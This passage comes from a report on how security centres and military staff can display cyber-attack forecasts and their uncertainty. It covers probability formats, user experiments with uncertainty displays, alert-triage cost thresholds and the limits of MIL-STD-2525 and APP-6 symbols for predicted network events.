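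Keeping these doubts separate helps because different actions reduce them. A telephone call can reveal that the map is out of date, but not whether the intruder is about to lose interest. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) similarly distinguish uncertainty that forecasters can put into numbers, such as the spread of likely wind speeds, from doubts that rest on judgement, such as low confidence in a model that ignores the season. They note that when a forecast omits its uncertainty, readers guess it, and their guesses vary widely.

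### One forecast in five formats

The table shows the fuel-server forecast in five formats. The figures for other machines and for timing are invented.

| Format | On the screen | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 64% | The figure is exact, or the attack will happen |
| Frequency | 64 of 100 such cases | Somebody has counted 100 similar intrusions |
| Verbal grade | Likely | Anything from about 55 to 90 per cent |
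| Ranked list | Fuel server 64%, mail server 15%, personnel server 9%, another machine 5%, no further move 7% | The fuel server is the target |
| Range of times | 10 to 70 minutes | An attack in that hour is almost certain |

A percentage is the easiest way to show uncertainty if operators must compare it with a threshold for action, but people tend to read single figures as more exact than they are. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which people misread even their bathroom scales this way.

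A frequency such as "64 of 100" makes it harder to overlook the 36 cases in which the intruder fails. But the 64 comes from combining estimates for each step, not from counting 100 cases. A longer but more accurate wording would be "if these estimates are right, 64 of 100 intruders at this stage would reach the server". A screen should also keep to one format. In *UncertaintyVis* (2026), a study of software that turns text into charts, readers found it tiring when a text mixed percentages with phrases such as "one in ten".

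Verbal grades are quick to say over a telephone, but people attach different probabilities to the same word. Official scales only partly solve this because they define the words differently. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent in the US intelligence community's standard and 60 to 90 per cent in NATO's intelligence doctrine. The fuel-server forecast is "likely" on both scales, but an 85 per cent forecast would be "very likely" on the US scale and only "likely" on NATO's. Printing the number beside the word removes the ambiguity.

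The percentages in the ranked list add up to 100 only if the intruder goes for a single server. The list needs separate entries for "another machine" and "no further move", because only the first is a reason to search elsewhere. Software that ranks a fixed set of options can't calculate the chance of one outside that set, so staff have to estimate it from their records. If intruders went somewhere unlisted in six of the last 120 incidents, the entry for "another machine" would be 5 per cent.

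Conformal prediction uses past cases to set the length of the list so that it contains the right answer at a stated rate, say 90 per cent of the time. The list grows when the software is unsure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which people chose the right answer more often with such lists than with fixed-length lists that contained it equally often. The list alone does not show which entry is most credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, so the display should keep the percentages. The stated rate holds only while new cases resemble past ones, and new cases stop resembling them when an attacker changes methods.

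The range of times is the easiest to misread. Suppose the overall chance of an attack on the server is 64 per cent, and three quarters of the intruders who reach it do so between 10 and 70 minutes from now, an eighth sooner and an eighth later. The chance of an attack within the range is then 0.64 × 0.75, or 48 per cent, and the chance of one in the first ten minutes is 8 per cent. A screen that shows the range therefore has to show the overall chance as well.

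### Experiments with buses, wind and ice

Some of the best evidence on how to show when something will happen comes from public transport. Fernandes and colleagues ran an online experiment comparing displays in a bus app, including sentences, ranges and several kinds of chart. Participants used the app to decide when to catch a simulated bus. After each decision they learned when the bus had come, and they earned more for good timing.

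The most successful display was a dot plot, which spreads 50 dots along a timeline, each standing for a 2 per cent chance. People who used it earned 97 per cent of what the best possible strategy would have earned, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time, and their decisions were more consistent. People who read the probability in a sentence did less well, and their results depended on which probability the sentence gave.

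For the fuel server, 32 of the 50 dots would lie along the timeline and 18 would sit in a box marked "server not reached". Suppose a response takes 25 minutes and 16 dots lie to the left of the 25-minute mark. The operator can see that a response started now would come too late in 16 cases, prevent an attack in 16 and be unnecessary in 18, a breakdown that no percentage or range in the table gives.

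Fygenson and colleagues studied the effect of adding a label for the forecasters' confidence to a forecast. In three preregistered experiments, 923 members of the public played electricity grid operators deciding whether to switch off a circuit before high winds could start a wildfire. Each chart showed a band of likely wind speeds. The payment rules made switching off worthwhile once the chance of dangerous wind passed 35 per cent, close to the one-in-three chance at which the operator in an earlier example should disconnect the convoy server.

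A low-confidence label made people less decisive. It made them more likely to switch off when the chance of dangerous wind was 25 per cent, and less likely to when the chance was 50 or 75 per cent. A high-confidence label changed their decisions little, and "medium" did not differ consistently from "high", so designers gain little from a middle level. A low-confidence label on the 64 per cent forecast would probably make operators slower to disconnect the fuel server. It is less clear whether they should be slower, and the researchers leave open how much low confidence should change such a decision.

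The way uncertainty is drawn can also change a decision. *Decisions in the Balance*, a 2026 preprint on the same wildfire task, compared 15 visual and five written presentations of the same forecasts. Participants responded mainly to how wide the uncertain area looked and whether any of it crossed the danger line. Professional grid operators were more cautious overall but responded to the same cues. Drawing a band that covers 95 per cent of outcomes instead of 50 per cent will therefore tend to lead to more shutdowns from the same forecast. Matzen, Howell and colleagues, in *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns*, likewise found that people decide differently when they see the same uncertainty as numbers rather than as a picture.

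Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked people to use overnight temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Uncertainty estimates improved their decisions and reduced the effect of wrong forecasts. That would be valuable in a security centre, where many warnings do not come true.

Professionals may not welcome seeing a prediction's uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurse schedulers who tested a forecasting tool were less confident in their decisions when it displayed the uncertainty of the forecast. Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. The group was small, and lower confidence does not mean worse decisions. Some doubt may help an overconfident commander, but it may also cause hesitation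 when there are only two minutes to decide.

It is uncertain how far this applies to intrusions. An intruder who knows that a centre disconnects servers when the forecast probability reaches one in three can try to keep it just below that level, whereas the wind doesn't respond to an operator switching off a circuit and a bus driver gains nothing by making the app look wrong. McCallam and colleagues report a working group's warning that an adversary who could manipulate the prediction method could create any picture of the situation they wanted. A clear display would then make the false picture more convincing.

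The experiments also used forecasts that were correct by design. In the wind study, when the chart showed a 25 per cent chance of dangerous wind, it followed in 25 per cent of cases. No security centre can promise forecasts that reliable. The bus users improved with practice because they saw the result of every decision, but analysts seldom find out whether a forecast was right. The findings about misreading probably transfer better to cyber defence, because they concern how people read a graphic, whatever its subject. The grid operators, who are professionals, misread graphics in similar ways.

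### Matching the display to the cost of a mistake

Even a correct percentage doesn't show an operator what to do. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, published in January 2026, uses a simulation without human participants to test displays built on the cost-based thresholds described earlier. Two standard machine-learning models, a logistic regression and a random forest, gave each record in a public set of network traffic a probability of being an attack, and fixed rules stood in for the analysts. The simulation counted a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the sensible threshold for escalating an alert was a probability of 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent.

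The simulated analysts used three displays. With the verdict alone, they escalated an alert at a probability of 50 per cent. With the model's raw score, they escalated at 70 per cent, because the researchers assumed that analysts act only on high scores. The third display, which the researchers call aligned, corrects the probability and recommends escalating at 9.1 per cent.

| Model | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
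|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Verdict only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Verdict only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned display cut the total cost to about a sixth with one model and a fifteenth with the other. Much of that gain probably comes from lowering the threshold, which a centre could do without changing its screens. The simulated analysts always followed the recommendation, but a real analyst who sees a 12 per cent probability may close the alert anyway. The harm from raw scores depends on the assumed 70 per cent rule, and with the random forest the raw score led to a slightly lower total cost than the bare verdict.

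More than half of the records in the test data are attacks, so the extra false alarms came with many more detected attacks than they would on a real network. Staff on a real network would also have to recalibrate the probabilities.

The display labels probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent as highly uncertain, and a safety rule escalates those alerts even if they fall below the threshold for action. The rule can never have any effect, because the threshold is 9.1 per cent and all those alerts are already far above it. An alert at 8 per cent is labelled "low uncertainty", although a small error in its probability would reverse the decision. It would be more useful to label forecasts close to the threshold.

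For the fuel server, a designer could draw the 64 per cent as a bar marked with the thresholds for investigating (9 per cent) and disconnecting (33 per cent). The commander would have to agree in advance on how much harm each outcome would do, and revise those estimates as the mission changes. The researchers plan to test their displays with 25 graduate students and 15 security or IT practitioners, but have not yet done so.

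### How finely to break uncertainty down

A single percentage doesn't show which steps of the reasoning are uncertain, so designers may want to show one for each step. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in finer detail makes people check more. The 192 participants were American adults without medical jobs, nearly all of them graduates. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of a language model's written answers, half of which were wrong. They could open linked sources or search the web before deciding.

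The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, one saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a percentage for each argument, and one saw each word shaded red according to its uncertainty.

| | None | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
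| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading each word made people agree with the AI more often. People who saw the diagram searched the web less and opened a linked source on 31.8 per cent of questions, compared with 55.7 per cent for people who saw no uncertainty display. They seem to have treated the diagram as a check in itself. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly.

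An attack graph with a probability on every step resembles that diagram. An analyst might spend her time comparing the probabilities for the password and the unpatched service and never open the login record. A link from each step to its log entry would make checking the evidence as easy as reading the probability. The university analysts who used the Companion relied on evidence they could check in seconds.

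The study can't show that detail alone caused these effects, because each level of detail was drawn in a different style. The researchers deliberately used uncalibrated uncertainty figures to reflect what current systems show. Better-calibrated figures might have led people to check the right answers less and the wrong ones more. The participants were also answering questions beyond their knowledge, whereas an analyst can often judge a log entry for herself.

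### Displays that mislead

If a display highlights only one route, operators may mistake it for the intruder's actual plan. An operator who sees only the password route to the fuel server, for example, may reset the password and think the server is safe, although the intruder still has a 28 per cent chance of reaching it through the unpatched service. Drawing every route works when there are two, but the lines would hide the server if there were 40. A compromise is to draw the three most likely routes and give the combined chance of the others in one line of text.

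Colour without a scale leaves readers to guess what it measures. Red on a fuel server might mean that the server is likely to fall to an attack, that it is important to the base, or that there is little data about it. Fygenson and colleagues used red, yellow and green to show forecasters' confidence, but participants rated the colours as a natural sign of danger. An operator could therefore mistake an uncertain forecast for an urgent one. The researchers also drew a dark blur around the forecast to show low confidence, and participants associated it with danger more than they did a blurred icon. Designers can avoid this confusion by using colour for only one quantity and printing the number beside it. On a map of hundreds of machines, there may be room for numbers only beside the predicted targets.

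False precision is harder to notice. A screen might show 63.7 per cent even though the figure rests on guesses. Suppose the experts who supplied the guesses would accept 0.4 to 0.6 for using the password and 0.3 to 0.5 for exploiting the service. The server's figure could then be anywhere from 53 to 74 per cent. "About 65 per cent (53 to 74)" reflects the uncertainty better, but it takes longer to read and may reduce confidence somewhat, as it did among the nurses. Here the whole range lies above the one in three that would justify disconnection, so it doesn't affect the decision. A display could save time by showing the range only when the range crosses a threshold. Rounding should never produce 0 or 100, because the NATO group thought certainty was unattainable.

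Raw model scores often run from 0 to 1 and so look like probabilities. If 30 of the last 200 alerts with scores near 0.64 turned out to be attacks, an alert with that score has about a 15 per cent chance of being an attack. Staff can use such records to convert scores into calibrated forecasts, but they need a few hundred cases with known outcomes and must repeat the work as attackers change. Until then, the screen can show a rank, such as "fourth of today's 118 alerts". Operators are unlikely to mistake a rank for a probability, but the commander can't compare it with a probability threshold.

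A prediction becomes misleading if the screen keeps showing the original number, because the chance of an attack falls as quiet minutes pass, as in the convoy example. On a dot plot, the software can remove each dot as the time it represents passes, so that the operator sees the chance fall. This works only if the server's logs are still arriving, because a broken sensor would report nothing even during an attack. Since the number changes, staff have to give the time whenever they quote it. The expired forecast should stay in the record so that staff can check its accuracy later.

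### Keeping apart what is known, not known and thought

The NATO group's rule suggests a screen with three separate areas. For the fuel server they might contain the following.

| Area | Contents |
|---|---|
| Known | At 3.10 a process on the laptop read stored passwords, and the log entry is available. Staff last updated the network map nine days ago. |
| Not known | Whether the stolen password still opens the fuel server. Whether the laptop's user was running an authorised test. Whether there is a route missing from the map. |
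| Thought | There is a 64 per cent chance that the intruder will reach the fuel server, most likely with the password. If so, the likeliest time is 10 to 70 minutes from the alert. |

Designers must put only recorded events in the "known" area. A log entry showing that a process read the passwords belongs there, but "an intruder stole the passwords" is an interpretation, and would be wrong if the laptop's user was running a test. The recommendation to disconnect the server doesn't belong in any of the three areas, because it depends on how much the commander values the server as well as on the forecast. It should be displayed separately, along with what would be lost by following it.

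The "not known" area is the hardest to fill. Software can list data that it expected but did not receive, such as missing logs, but not a flaw that only the attacker knows. A general warning that attack routes may be missing would therefore have to stay on the screen permanently, and staff would soon stop reading it. They would also stop reading a long list of unknowns.

One way to keep the list short is to include only the unknowns that could change the decision. If the stolen password no longer opens the fuel server, only the service route remains and the forecast drops to 28 per cent, below the one-in-three threshold for disconnection. Whether the password still works therefore goes at the top of the list, and the operator can find out in a minute by checking when it was last changed. A third route missing from the map would raise the forecast, which is already high enough to justify disconnection,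 so finding that route matters less to the decision.

The three areas take up more of the screen than one number and take longer to read, perhaps half a minute on a first look. No published experiment appears to have tested whether network defenders make better decisions with this layout. An analyst can follow the same order when telephoning the commander, saying that somebody has read the passwords on a laptop, that she doesn't yet know whether they still work, and that she thinks the fuel server is the most likely target, with a probability of about 65 per cent.

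## Which symbols could mark a predicted cyber event?

The analyst's telephone call reaches one commander. For other headquarters to see the forecast on their own maps, staff need a symbol that software can transmit and that officers can read correctly without speaking to the analyst. Armed forces already share a large set of map symbols that can show a server, a hostile unit or a network outage, but it is harder to use them to show that an event has not happened yet.

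### How a military symbol works

Military symbols follow two closely related standards, MIL-STD-2525 in the United States and APP-6 in NATO. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), the edition that introduced symbols for cyberspace, builds each symbol from up to five parts.

- The frame is the border. Its shape shows whose side the object is on and whether it operates on land, at sea, in the air or in space. On land, a friendly unit has a rectangle and a hostile one a diamond. A solid or dashed line shows whether the object is there now.
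- The fill is the colour inside the frame: blue for friendly, red for hostile, green for neutral and yellow for unknown. The frame's shape gives the same information, so the symbol still works in black and white.
- The icon, in the middle, is a picture or up to four letters showing what the object is.
- A modifier is a smaller picture, or up to three characters, that adds detail beside the icon.
- Amplifiers stand outside the frame and give details such as a time, a speed or a comment.

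Software can send a symbol to another headquarters as a 20-digit code, and the receiving system draws it from its own library. The digits record the version of the standard and the object's identity (such as friendly or hostile), status and type. They have no room for free text, so a probability or comment must be sent separately.

APP-6, which NATO first published in 1986 for land forces, now uses the same building blocks. *Cyber Symbology*, a 2019 paper for NATO by Varga, Winkelholz and Träber-Burdin, reviewed how both standards handle cyberspace and reported that the two organisations were working towards a common set of symbols.

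### The cyberspace symbols of 2014

The 2014 edition has 44 cyberspace icons in six groups.

| Group | Icons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet (a network of hijacked machines) | 4 | The person running it, a hijacked machine |
| Infection | 10 | An advanced persistent threat that spreads by itself |
| Health and status | 4 | Normal, impaired, network outage |
| Device type | 12 | Mail server, file server, firewall |
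| Device domain | 5 | Military, contractor, industrial control |
| Effect | 9 | Data manipulation, exfiltration, network outage |

The icons are short codes. BC2 marks the command and control of a botnet, AC2 marks an advanced persistent threat with command and control, and XFL marks exfiltration, the removal of data. A network outage has two codes, OUT for the condition of a network and NOT for an effect on it. An English speaker may well read NOT inside a frame as the word "not".

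None of the 44 icons shows a stolen password or an intruder moving from one machine to another, the events the sergeant's tool deals with. An officer could use them to mark the convoy server as a file server, but not to show how the intruder is expected to reach it.

The 2014 edition also has no frame for cyberspace itself, so the user borrows one from the physical world. The Department of Defense gives the example of a friendly web server in the air. The symbol's 20-digit code places it in the cyberspace set, but no digit appears to record whether to use the air or the land frame. Two headquarters could therefore draw different frames from the same code.

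### Drawing a predicted network outage

Suppose at 2.20 a tool forecasts a 60 per cent chance that an intruder will bring down the supply base's network between three and four in the morning. A staff officer following the 2014 rules could reasonably draw this forecast in three ways, because the cyberspace appendix has no rule on whose identity the symbol for an outage should show.

| Intended meaning | Identity and icon | Frame line | Code |
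|---|---|---|---|
| Our network will be down | Friend, OUT | Dashed | 10036010001302000000 |
| An enemy will cause an outage | Hostile, NOT | Dashed | 10066010001607000000 |
| A suspected enemy will cause an outage | Suspect, NOT | Dotted | 10056010001607000000 |

The seventh digit gives the status. In all three codes it is 1, which can mean planned, anticipated or suspected. A dashed frame can also mean any of these statuses.

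With the friendly version, a commander could mistake the forecast for routine work. If the base's administrators have scheduled a maintenance shutdown for three o'clock, its correct symbol is identical to the forecast's in every digit.

The hostile version avoids this confusion, but it could mean either an outage that the tool expects at three o'clock or one that somebody suspects is already happening. Staff should prepare the backup server in the first case and check whether the network is working in the second.

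Analysts will often prefer the suspect identity, because early in an intrusion they seldom know who is behind it. In the 2014 edition, a suspect's frame is a line of alternating black and white dots, and under the edition's rules software does not display status on it. A forecast outage by a suspected attacker therefore looks the same as a current one. Varga and colleagues describe the same rule. The codes for the two outages still differ in the seventh digit, which is 0 for the current one. Software could use that digit to add a warning, but an officer with a printed map would not see it.

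The similar terms make the mistake easier. A "suspect" identity means that the object may be hostile, while a "suspected" status means that it may be there. An analyst can be sure that an outage is coming but unsure who will cause it, or the reverse. If the analyst is unsure of both, the rule hides one of the two doubts.

The gap predates the 2014 edition of the standard. In the 2008 edition, the Department of Defense accepted that users could not show planned status on a symbol drawn as a dot or as an unframed, filled icon.

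Estimates of the present cause a related problem. When software calculates a ship's current position from its last known course and speed, the 2014 rules give the ship a solid frame, as if somebody had just seen it there. A dotted trail can show that the position is calculated. If designers used the solid frame for intrusions but left out the trail, a tool's inference that the intruder is already on the convoy server would look the same as a log entry recording the login.

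### The current editions

The current US edition of the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), known as 2525E, is dated 31 December 2022. NATO (2023) published its current edition, also labelled E, that October. Users still build symbols much as they did under earlier editions. In i2 Group's *Creating and editing military symbols*, a manual for mapping software that follows both new editions, users choose a symbol set and modifiers, then add amplifiers.

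According to Varga and colleagues, US Joint Staff representatives had recognised that the 2014 set of cyberspace symbols needed improving. A working group they set up devised a modifier, CYB, that users could add to any land, sea, air or space symbol to show that it has a cyber element. Commanders have only one new mark to learn, but it doesn't show what is happening in cyberspace or when.

The publishers' summaries of the new editions don't cover the status rule or the cyberspace icons. It is certain only for the 2014 edition that the dashed line is lost on suspects, so staff should check the rule in the edition they use.

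Even a corrected rule would not reach every screen at once. *Military symbology styles*, documentation from the large mapping-software company Esri, lists eight editions of US and NATO symbol standards that Esri's products can draw, including the 2014 one. If one headquarters has moved to the 2022 edition and its neighbour has not, their officers may see the same forecast drawn differently.

### Symbols made for maps

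US doctrine divides cyberspace into three layers. The physical layer is the hardware, such as the convoy server. The logical layer consists of the addresses, programs and connections that link machines, such as the route from the laptop to the server. The persona layer consists of accounts, such as the one belonging to the clerk whose password the intruder stole.

The sergeant's forecast, that the intruder will use the clerk's account to cross the network and enter the server, involves all three. A map symbol can show where the server is but not the account or the route. McCroskey and Mock (2017) made this their main complaint about the 2014 set in *Operational Graphics for Cyberspace*. Both are retired officers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which helps the Pentagon evaluate cyber defence in major exercises. The standard's cyber appendix fills only nine of its 885 pages. McCroskey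 and Mock put the figure at three, but their complaint that cyber symbols got too little space still holds.

Distance on a map also means little to an intruder, as with the arrow from Ferrol to Madrid. McCroskey and Mock measure distance in hops, the number of connections between two computers. The 2014 standard uses a dotted circle to show the farthest a ship could have travelled from its last known position at top speed, but nobody can draw such a circle around an intruder on a geographical map.

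Some targets have no single position. Varga and colleagues give the example of a drone, whose cyber characteristics include its ground station, its satellite link and the network inside the aircraft. The symbol for a predicted attack on the satellite link could go beside any of these, and each position would suggest protecting something different.

Control is also harder to show, because a symbol's frame can show only one identity. McCroskey and Mock note that two sides can control the same server at once, as when an intruder has a working password without the owners knowing. They shade a device red once the enemy controls it. Their published set has no separate shading for a device the enemy is likely to control soon, which a forecast would need.

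### What designers have proposed

McCroskey and Mock adapt the graphics that armies use for land battles. They draw a firewall as a fortification and a network as an area with its own coloured boundary. A unit that works in cyberspace gets a hexagonal frame, turned 30 degrees if the unit is hostile. They argue that a general who has never heard of a password-stealing program will still understand red arrows going around his fortifications.

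Their arrows show how an attacker gets in, which operators need to know to choose the right response. "Bypass" means that the attacker uses a stolen password, and "breach" means that the attacker breaks through with an exploit. For the sergeant's forecast, an officer would draw a bypass arrow from the laptop to the convoy server and add the key symbol for a stolen password. If the tool expected the intruder to exploit an unpatched service, the officer would draw a breach arrow instead.

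The land analogy can also mislead. McCroskey and Mock concede that "contain" (surround an enemy) and "fix" (pin him in place) are not strictly possible in cyberspace. They use "exfiltrate" for data leaving the network, but soldiers use it for getting their own people out of enemy territory by stealth. An infantry officer who sees the "exfiltrate" symbol beside a friendly server could think friendly forces are escaping.

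Their colours also conflict with the standard. Keys for user, system and domain passwords are yellow, purple and green respectively. A domain password gives control of everything in a network, so the most dangerous key has the colour that the standard uses for neutral. Unless the keys also differ in shape, staff could not tell them apart on a black-and-white printout.

Fugate and Gutzwiller, whose work Varga and colleagues summarise, argue that designers should not treat cyberspace as part of the physical picture. They object that map symbols show where something is but not how or why an attack is happening, and that users who know the physical symbols may read cyber information as if it were physical. Their alternative, the JCD Storybook, shows an incident as a row of simple shapes. Squares stand for devices, circles for users and hexagons for software, and colours show how far each can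 be trusted. Their published example shows an untrusted user scanning a trusted military web server from a machine of unknown trust.

The Storybook can show the account, the laptop and the server without placing them on a map, which suits the sergeant's forecast. But it has no mark for future events, and its shapes have different meanings from those in the other sets.

| Mark | 2014 standard, on land | McCroskey and Mock | Storybook |
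|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Neutral unit | Workstation | Device |
| Circle | Friendly equipment | Server | User |
| Hexagon | Not used as a frame | Cyber unit | Software |
| Broken outline | Planned, anticipated or suspected | No separate meaning | Vulnerable device |

The last row matters most for forecasts. An officer trained on the standard would take a broken outline around the convoy server to mean that the server is due to arrive or is suspected to be there. In the Storybook, the same outline means that the server has a weakness. A forecast may well concern a vulnerable server, so a designer who mixed the two sets would need the same outline to show both the forecast and the weakness.

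The designers of Plan X, the Pentagon programme that tested virtual-reality headsets, instead wanted symbols clear enough for inexperienced users to see the state of a network and act on it. Varga and colleagues describe this goal but reproduce none of the programme's symbols and report no results. Symbols made easy for novices also have a drawback when they mark a forecast, because a novice may not know to look for the forecast's qualifications.

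Pictures could also mark a predicted event. Varga and colleagues distinguish icons, which look like what they represent, from symbols, whose meaning people have to learn. A magnifying glass for "search" needs little explanation. Pictures work well for objects such as printers and servers but poorly for abstract ideas such as predictions. A small clock beside the convoy server could mean a forecast attack, a scheduled restart or a slow connection. Letters are harder to learn but can have a more exact meaning.

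Varga and colleagues don't propose a symbol set of their own. They think it illogical to expect one set to serve every tier of US network defence, because staff at a local base and at Cyber Command have different tasks. This view is hard to reconcile with the main purpose of a standard, and with the earlier NATO recommendation that the alliance work towards common symbols. A reasonable compromise would be a few shared symbols to mark the event, its target and its status as a forecast, with each tier adding the detail it needs in text.

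None of the published accounts of these proposals includes a test with users. Fugate and Gutzwiller called for an evaluation of whether their symbols improve decisions. Stokes complained in *Putting Meat on the Bone*, a 2023 article in a US Marine Corps journal, that cyber units still lacked a coherent set of symbols. Stokes's wording closely follows McCroskey and Mock's, so the complaint probably describes the 2014 set and is weak evidence about the 2022 edition.

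### What the symbol should carry and what should be text

A forecast has at least seven pieces of information that another headquarters might need. The 2014 standard has a possible place for each.

| Information | Nearest place in the standard | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Icon | No icon for a stolen password or a move between machines |
| Target | Position on the map, or a name of up to 30 characters | Machines in one room share a position |
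| That it is a forecast | Dashed frame | Also means planned or suspected, and disappears on suspects |
| Probability | Two-character evaluation rating | Made for reports of past or present facts |
| Time window | Date and time, up to 16 characters | Made for one time, not a range |
| Source | Comment of up to 20 characters | Each system decides what the field holds |
| Age | Second comment of up to 20 characters | Same |

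Officers already know the evaluation rating, but it is too imprecise to show how likely a predicted event is. A letter from A to F grades the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 grades the credibility of the information. A forecast cannot be rated 1, "confirmed by other sources", before the event. A 2, "probably true", could describe a forecast of 60 or 85 per cent. A commander who would disconnect a server at a probability of one in three cannot tell whether a 3, "possibly true", is above or below that level.

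The standard also allows an "area of uncertainty", a shape drawn around an object's most likely location. This suits a submarine, but around a predicted cyber target the shape would include whatever machines are nearby on the map, even though the intruder's second most likely target may be in another city.

The two comment fields can hold most of the remaining information. For the supply base, "P60 0300-0400Z" takes 14 characters and gives the probability and the window, with Z for Greenwich time. "TOOL A AS OF 0220Z" takes 18 and gives the source and age. The text must be updated as the probability falls, and the receiving headquarters may use those fields for something else.

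A forecast needs a mark that nothing else uses. This could be a three-letter modifier inside the frame, such as FCT for "forecast", which would stay legible on a suspect's frame, in black and white and in a hand-drawn sketch. The 2014 cyberspace symbols have no modifiers, so the space inside the frame and the four digits that record modifiers are both free. CYB is a precedent for the format. However, small letters vanish when the user zooms out, and not every ally will guess what an English abbreviation means. The committee that manages the US standard and NATO's symbology panel would both have to agree to the modifier.

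Text that opens from the symbol should hold the other information, including the log entries behind the forecast, the other likely targets, what is not known and the recommended response. A symbol for the response would be especially risky, because an officer could not easily tell whether the action had been proposed, ordered or completed.

### Testing for recognition and misreading

Varga and colleagues recommend that designers begin by interviewing users about their tasks, then test and refine their designs with representative users in realistic scenarios. In a simple first test of a forecast symbol, officers from several nations could look at it without a legend and write down what it means. The test should also include symbols for a current outage, a scheduled shutdown and an unconfirmed report, since officers who see only forecasts will soon answer "forecast" every time.

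Researchers should record which wrong answer people give, because the errors have different consequences. An officer who mistakes the forecast for a current outage may switch to the backup server too early, while one who mistakes it for maintenance will do nothing.

Small tests can't rule out rare mistakes. If 50 officers read the symbol and none misreads it, the true rate of misreading could still be about 6 per cent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 officers to read the symbol without error.

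A second test should cover the whole process of sending a symbol. One officer would turn a written forecast into a symbol, software would send its code to a system that uses another edition of the symbol standard, and an officer there would write down what the symbol means. Comparing that description with the forecast would reveal lost information, such as the missing status on a suspect's frame, that a test with printed pictures would miss. Researchers could repeat the test with black-and-white printouts, small symbols and tired staff, since the Department of Defense tells designers to allow for lighting, symbol size and fatigue. People have to learn symbols, so officers should also retake the test some weeks after training to check whether they remember them.

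A third test would measure how people act on the forecast, since reading it correctly is only part of the question. One group would get the forecast as a symbol with its two lines of text, and another would get the same facts in a sentence. Researchers would compare how quickly each group decided, what it chose to do and how many people checked the time of the forecast. Officers' preferences would not be enough to choose between the formats, because the Department of Defense warns in its guidance on perspective displays that operators may like a type of display that makes their performance worse.
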